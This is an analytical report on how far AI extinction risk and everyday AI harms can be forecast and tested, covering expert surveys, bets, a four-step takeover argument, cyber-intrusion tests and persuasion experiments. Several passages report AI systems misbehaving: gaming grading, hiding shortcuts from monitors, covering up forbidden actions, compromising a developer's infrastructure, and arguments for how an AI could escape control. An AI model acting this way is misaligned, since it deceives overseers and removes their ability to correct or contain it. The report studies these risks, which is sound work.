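Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has ever recorded an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe hitting the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming. Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI forecasters have neither a record of past cases to count nor a theory to extrapolate with. The nearest attempts compare the computing needs of a human-level AI with those of the brain, which doesn't help in judging whether people would lose control of it.

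The base rate for extinction by AI depends largely on what AI is compared to. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander to the economist Tyler Cowen, gives two examples. In one, people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. In the other, a species in the human family has given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out about a dozen times, so the base rate is about 100%. Alexander argues that neither count settles the question without a reason to prefer it.

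Both counts also have flaws of their own. *Homo habilis* didn't build its successor, and a species that evolves into another hasn't been killed by it. The list of inventions couldn't include one that killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to write it. Even taken at face value, a hundred harmless inventions don't imply zero risk. If each had carried a 3% chance of ending humanity, people would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving all hundred.

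Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far can't test the claim either, because the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal expects that such a count would produce a very low probability of extinction, but only for AI as it is now.

### Waiting, experimenting and modelling

A warning is useful only if it comes before the event. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extinction forecasts but accept that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late." Acting on a warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If governments held back the most powerful AI and nothing terrible happened, people who had feared extinction would say the precautions had worked, while sceptics would say there had never been any danger.

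Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run an experiment to test whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't. Less direct experiments typically involve building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. They therefore turn to theory and ask what a mathematical model would have to include to be informative.

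The hypothesis they consider is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In their version, virtually any goal that people specify for an AI will lead to human extinction if the AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. People can't specify what they value perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of physics.
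2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. If it goes far enough, people die, because they depend on those surroundings.
4. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI. It could work through people, copy itself, disable the restriction or do something that nobody had foreseen.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because she has pointed it at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They can settle Bob's argument with a crude model as long as the Moon moves in it, but not with a model in which the Moon stands still, however accurate the rest is.

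They then look for the equivalent of the moving Moon in each step of the AI argument. A simulation in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" can't test step 1, because it leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. A shooter video game can't test step 2, because most of the scenery is inert and an AI has little to dismantle. A test of step 3 needs a world in which something can represent human extinction, and a test of step 4 needs at least one of the escape routes.

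A rigorous answer also requires a model simple enough that experts can find a strategy close to the best one for each goal and prove that it is that close. Some variants of poker are simple enough, but they leave out the things the extinction argument is about. The real world includes those things but is far too complicated to solve.

Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model meeting all of them may be too complex to analyse, and that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". This is a conjecture, and they allow that people might study parts of the problem separately in simpler models. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which real AI may never approach. But their warning applies to reassuring models as much as alarming ones, because a simple model in which the AI behaves well may leave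 out something that would make a real AI dangerous.

### What AI researchers say when asked

Without a measurement, people often turn to expert surveys. The best known is the AI Impacts survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers answered the survey in October 2023, so the results reflect their views at that time.

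The survey asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run results. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Each participant also got one of three questions that were more direct.

| What the researchers had to estimate | Share who put it at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| The long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% |
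| AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet more researchers put the probability at 10% or above when asked about loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be chance, but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to picture. None of the direct questions measures extinction risk alone, because all three also include a permanent loss of power that people might survive.

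Wording had a much bigger effect on the researchers' dates. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Answers also depended on whether participants were asked for a year or a probability. Those who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance for all tasks 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave a probability for a given year implied 34 years. If rewording a question can move an answer by decades, it isn't safe to read much into the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction.

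Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That could be a settled judgement, or 5% could be what people tend to say when something seems unlikely but too serious to dismiss. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the researchers came to expect machines to do every task 13 years sooner.

Critics object to the survey's funding as well as its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect that funding from effective altruism, a movement that has supported campaigns on extinction risk, influenced how the survey framed the subject. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think the risk is real. She ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed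 the results as coming "soon".

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to treating AI researchers as people who can foresee the future, and to asking them for probabilities of catastrophe. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 7.1% of answers were about jobs and only 3.4% were about existential risk. The paper appeared in March 2026, but AI researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, so its results are old too.

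The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, since one answer could go into up to three categories. The team also emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers but analysed only 4,260 responses, and people who reply to such emails may not be typical.

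O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the emphasis on existential risk. It does correct the claim that most AI researchers worry about extinction above all, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in 20 chance of killing everyone, and is certain that it is already spreading misinformation, could name misinformation as the top worry. Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs surveys, notes that open questions tend to pick up what is "top of mind". Such questions help show what people think about, but they don't measure how probable people think it is.

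In a more recent survey, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause various kinds of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if things carried on as they were. In the chart that Scribner published, dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, and false information the lowest, at 12.8%. Like Amodei's number, these estimates are for catastrophe rather than extinction, so people should be able to check them in 2031.

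### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on p(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and that p(doom) deserves the same treatment. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's strong feeling isn't one. The estimates also vary by a factor of 100 or more, even within a single tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They think governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that do some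 good even if the risk is negligible.

One reply is that a government can't avoid using a number for the risk, because its decisions imply one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If we value 8 billion lives at only $1 million each, the rule is worth having when the risk is above about one in 80,000. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the risk is lower than that or the rule wouldn't work.

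The same sum illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that when the loss is that large, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any precaution. If the loss also includes the value of all future generations, nothing else can outweigh it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. The "tenth" in the example is also a guess, and has no better basis than the probabilities they object to.

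Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimism, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.015% for an optimist. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about the same unobserved event. Englander, a reader of the essay, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer part of this by arguing that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it can't show that the risk is small.

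We can't work out the chance of extinction from our ignorance of what AI will do, either. Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. He says that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, nobody would be comforted by knowing nothing about its purpose. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't justify putting the chance that they would kill everyone at 1%, he argues. Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. But he goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance of being true. Someone equally ignorant about AI, pandemics and nuclear war can't give each of them a 50% chance of being what finally kills everyone, because the chances would add up to 150%.

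Whether uncertainty is a reason for alarm depends on how things usually go when nobody knows what they are doing. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* contrasts modern aviation, where a disaster often takes several independent failures, with a new computer program, which usually fails the first time someone runs it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) If building superintelligence is like flying an airliner, not knowing the details is no great cause for alarm, but if it is like running new code, the same ignorance is a reason to expect failure. People who disagree about extinction often disagree about which comparison fits, and you can't tell which one someone has in mind from their probability of extinction alone.

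It may also be unclear what the probability assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that works. One person's 5% may therefore assume very little safety work, while another's may assume a great deal, in which case it would not be a reason to cut that work back.

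The sceptics' claim that AI will never kill everyone is no easier to test, because only extinction could refute it and no number of safe years could prove it. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence. It is fair to demand such predictions, but the demand applies equally to anyone who is sure that superintelligence will be safe.

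### Betting on the end of the world

In an ordinary bet on extinction, the pessimist can't collect after winning. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky therefore agreed in January 2017 that the optimist would pay first. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left "running around on the surface of the Earth".

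Without interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. But he can invest the money for 13 years. If he earns 2% a year above inflation, the break-even chance falls to about 35%. At 5.5% it falls to roughly zero, because the $100 would grow into the $200 he owes. Caplan therefore saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from any other loan.

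The 35% and 50% figures are also not necessarily Yudkowsky's p(doom). He said in a comment that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, on a Go match and on the 2016 election, while Caplan kept winning, and that he proposed this one partly as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive.

Others have since copied the design. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030. Colbourn has also taken a similar €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. His opponent in that bet puts the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, according to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thinks doom is about 90% likely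 once it arrives. If people are still alive in 2028, that will count against his view, but much less if nobody has built AGI by then.

Either side could collect on a bet about economic growth, unlike one about extinction. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes as $60,000 from MacAskill's side and $240,000 from Moll's. These odds favor MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's only if it is below.

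## Which steps of the extinction argument can be tested?

Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, but people should be around to see some of the events that lead up to it. The usual argument has four steps:

1. AI will surpass people at most intellectual work, including AI research.
2. People won't be able to shape its goals reliably.
3. It could gain decisive power before people stop it.
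4. Everyone would then die.

Each step assumes the ones before it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Sceptics need to reject only one, and they differ about which.

### Step one: surpassing people

AI is already better at mathematics than nearly everyone. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for generations. But most intellectual work is much harder to check than a proof, which a computer can verify.

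The Remote Labor Index covers some of that work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Human judges decide whether an AI agent, a system that works through tasks by itself, has done each project at least as well as the professional the client paid. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 gives 41.3%.

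Better models may explain only part of the rise. For its newer results, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents better software and added a second agent to criticise their drafts. It allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because that model costs more to run. These changes hardly matter for step one, which concerns what AI can do with every advantage, but they make the trend a poor guide to when AI will reach a given level of ability.

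Marking the work is a bigger problem. When the centre tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although human judges had passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to see that it was crude. So the index still depends on people, who will struggle to mark the work once it is better than their own.

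If the score stayed near 40% for several years while companies kept training stronger models, step one would look much weaker. But a score above 50% wouldn't prove it, because freelance projects come with a clear brief, unlike running a hospital or a research programme.

AI research is the most important part of this step, because a system that can improve its successors might quickly lead to systems that surpass people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing the software that runs a finished model.

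These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so 46% doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of AI research. The rate could also stay flat while the agents improved, if researchers gave them harder work, or rise because researchers had learned which tasks not to give them.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed someone to step in at least once. The company used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded, and left out unclear cases.

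OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 target gives step one a date, but OpenAI both defines the goal and judges whether it has been met. An outsider might instead ask whether the company could take most of the people off a research project and still get as good a result in the same time.

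### Is AI already speeding up AI?

Before a model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures, using the company's own code as the unseen text. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, then looked for a trend across 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

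The faster rate could mean that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, but there are less dramatic explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the rate should drop again once the backlog is used up. If the new rate continues through 2027, this explanation will be much harder to believe.

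The measure also has gaps. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The models improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through later training. Since the measure missed so much of that progress, it could also exaggerate current progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

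Other measures differ on when progress sped up, or whether it did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures, starting around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but no acceleration on the fourth. METR's researchers acknowledged on 5 December that two broader capability indexes have no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

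nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still running in late 2026, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when nobody credited AI agents because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and many people did credit them. But both companies may simply have gained from the same new training methods at different times.

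Even if AI is speeding up research, progress may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's recent evidence strong support for the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate support for the view that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Progress has already roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power holding it back. This is evidence against the early bottleneck that some economists expected, but one could still appear later.

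Step one is therefore the most testable of the four, and most of the evidence from 2026 supports it. But the tests may not stay useful for long. METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Step two: shaping its goals

Developers can train a model to behave well and check that it does, but they need to know whether it will still behave well in situations unlike any in training.

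Training sometimes improves a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that after older Claude models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models instead on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but separate audits showed no benefit. A good score can therefore reflect either a general improvement or one limited to cases like those in the test.

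Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is more encouraging. Claude, working by itself, found ways to reduce all ten kinds of failure it was tested on, such as deception and flattery, without making the models less capable. But researchers already had benchmarks for all ten, and step two is partly about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that AI systems, including Claude, have aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents count against any claim that developers can already shape behaviour reliably, but they don't show that developers will never be able to.

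Google's evidence is mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google also described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, which is a small example of what step two predicts. However, Google noticed the effect and says it avoids such penalties for this reason.

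The extinction claim is about future models, so it is unclear how much tests of current ones bear on it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025), who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. For him, good behaviour by current models is weak evidence about much more capable successors. A sceptic can likewise discount bad behaviour by current models, since developers may fix it.

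Passing tests can't establish near-perfect reliability either. If a model passes all 10,000 varied tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 such cases. Millions of copies would handle 3,300 cases very quickly. Whether one failure would matter depends on step three.

The most convincing evidence against step two would be a long trend in which each generation of models misbehaved less than the one before, in tests that the developers had never seen, even as AI took over most AI research. People who still accepted step two would then have to argue that models behave well only until they are able to seize power. That might be true, but it couldn't be tested safely, because the experiment would have to give a model a real opportunity to seize power.

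### Step three: gaining decisive power

The closest thing to a test of this step is a simulated break-in. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, spent five months building a company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately adding any weak points. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

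The institute's head said it had expected the network to hold out for much longer. Its own experts had therefore underestimated the models, which is some evidence for the worried side. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the attackers:

- The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team was watching or responding.
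- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users.

The network's small size may also have made the test harder in some respects, because it gave an attacker fewer ways in. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than they could show on this network. The next version of the test will measure separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

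Even a perfect score on a much harder network would be far from decisive power. To take over, an AI would have to stay hidden or survive being discovered, in a world where defenders have AI too. It would also need money, computers and some control over the physical world. Running the same test against alert defenders with equally strong models would help. Step three would look less likely if the attackers kept losing as both sides improved, and more likely if they kept winning, though controlling a company's computers would still fall far short of controlling a country.

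Real incidents offer a little evidence about whether people can stop an AI that misbehaves. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Slowing down a whole company is harder than stopping one model, and slowing down an industry is harder still. When OpenAI put extra restrictions on its Astra model in August for security reasons, work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

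### Step four: everyone dies

People can only argue about this step, because no experiment bears on it. Kovarik and colleagues set out the main argument for it, in which an AI with a slightly wrong goal takes people's surroundings apart for resources. An AI might also kill people to prevent them from building a rival.

Neither reason makes the death of every person inevitable. An AI trained on human writing might end up with a goal that involves people in a way they wouldn't choose, so they could survive but permanently lose control of their future. An AI would also need people to keep the power stations and chip factories running until robots could do it without human labour, and we can observe whether robots can. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down too, though it might not predict this or might not act to avoid it.

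People who believe the first three steps can therefore disagree completely about the fourth, and no result from a laboratory would settle it.

### Misuse

The four steps leave out the possibility that people use AI to kill on a huge scale. That wouldn't require AI to surpass people at most things or have goals of its own.

Researchers can test part of the extinction argument by measuring whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

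This counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn anyone into a capable biologist, but it doesn't prove that they gave no help. If the trial had two equal groups and about half the novices would have succeeded without AI, it could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. The models tested are also more than a year old, and trained biologists might gain more from them than beginners do. A larger trial with current models would be better evidence, but succeeding at ordinary laboratory tasks would still be far from making a weapon, and even further from making one that could kill everybody.

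### Multiplying the steps

Each step's probability is the chance that it happens if the earlier steps do, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. Three people might each estimate the chance that all four steps happen by 2050.

| Probability of each step, if the earlier ones happen | Sceptical | Undecided | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people | 65% | 80% | 95% |
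| 2. People can't shape its goals reliably | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 3. It gains decisive power | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 4. Everyone dies | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| **All four** | **2%** | **8%** | **22%** |

*The numbers are invented for illustration.*

On every step, the undecided person's estimate is within 15 points of the other two, yet the worried person's total is 11 times the sceptic's. So two people can have very different p(doom)s without disagreeing strongly about any single step.

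If AI passed every test of step one and all three people in the table became certain of that step, their totals would rise only to about 3%, 10% and 23%. Most of their disagreement is about the later steps, where the evidence is weakest. News that AI has beaten another benchmark may be important for other reasons, but it shouldn't change their totals much.

The calculation goes wrong if people treat the steps as independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, steps two, three and four each have a 90% chance of happening; if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because if one step happens, AI is more likely to be hard to control, which makes the other steps more likely too.

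Breaking an argument into many steps also makes almost any conclusion look improbable. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of only 35%, and an author can usually split three steps into ten. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive makes survival look improbable in the same way.

Finally, a chain gives the probability of only one route to extinction, and leaving out other routes distorts low estimates the most. If the sceptic in the table also thinks misuse has a separate 3% chance of killing everyone, their total rises from 2% to about 5%. Adding the same 3% chance raises the worried person's total from 22% to about 24%.

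### What the sceptics predict

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who thinks the risk is tiny. A person who accepts step one and gives the whole chain a probability of 0.1% must give the other three steps about 10% each, or give one of them a probability close to zero. It is fair to ask which step they expect to fail and what would change their mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly respond to step three. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and expect people to hand over that power slowly. Unlike many sceptics, they make testable predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*.

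| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did | Most businesses reorganise their work around AI within a few years |
| More and more human work will consist of controlling AI | AI does long, important jobs with hardly anyone directing or checking it |
| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events | AI clearly and repeatedly beats teams of professional forecasters |
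| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI clearly beats professionals at exactly that |

So far, the prediction of slow diffusion seems right for the economy as a whole. A quarter of American workplaces use AI, and the share that expect to be using it within six months is only 3.2 percentage points higher. At that pace, half would be using it by about the end of 2030. Using AI is also much easier than reorganising around it. But the prediction covers decades, so a few years of slow adoption can't confirm it, just as a few safe years can't refute Hubinger.

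AI companies have adopted AI quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the research organisation got 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work. The extinction argument depends on fast adoption in a handful of laboratories, so slow adoption by dentists and law firms is weak evidence about step one. It is more relevant to step three, since an AI has less to seize if people haven't yet put it in charge of much.

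OpenAI's figures give the prediction about control some support, because people had to intervene in so many of the longer tasks. But the agents now finish twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help as they did in March. If the same happens with the longer tasks, people will supervise each task less, and the prediction will hold only if the number of tasks grows faster than supervision per task falls.

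The forecasting prediction is closer to being refuted. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction still holds because AI has caught up with the professionals but not clearly passed them. Another year of similar progress would probably refute it.

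In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anything could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that nobody has yet tested their prediction, which is about persuading people to act "against their own interests", because many people are glad to have given to charity. To test it directly, researchers would have to persuade people to do something they would regret, and no ethics committee is likely to allow that on a large enough scale to matter.

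## Which everyday harms can be measured, and how well?

Everyday harms should be much easier to test than extinction because they have living victims. But "AI is hurting people" can mean that a harm happened, that it happens often, or that it wouldn't have happened without AI, and evidence for one of these claims may not help establish the others.

Suppose a man sends £5,000 to a caller who sounds like his daughter. His bank statement proves the loss, but it can't show how many other parents paid that month, or whether the caller had cloned the daughter's voice with AI or mumbled on a bad line. Criminals ran this scam before voice cloning existed, so even proof that the voice was cloned wouldn't show that he lost the money because of AI.

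Researchers can run experiments on persuasion and hiring decisions, so they know a fair amount about whether AI causes harm in those areas, but very little about how often it does. Chatbot companies know roughly how many of their users are in distress, but not whether chatbots caused the distress. For fraud and hacking, both AI's role and the frequency of harm are mostly unknown.

### Persuasion

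The contest between AI and debate champions is also the best evidence on how much a chatbot can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who was trying to change their mind, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were randomly assigned to their conversations, so differences between the groups measure the effect of the conversation.

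| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When it was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

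Changing someone's mind isn't a harm in itself. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). The experiments make this distinction somewhat less clear. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a conversation partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

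Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a more clearly harmful use of AI, promoting conspiracy theories. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. So the harm depends a lot on developers' choices.

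All these effects come from conversations meant to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried a more realistic and more sinister set-up in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

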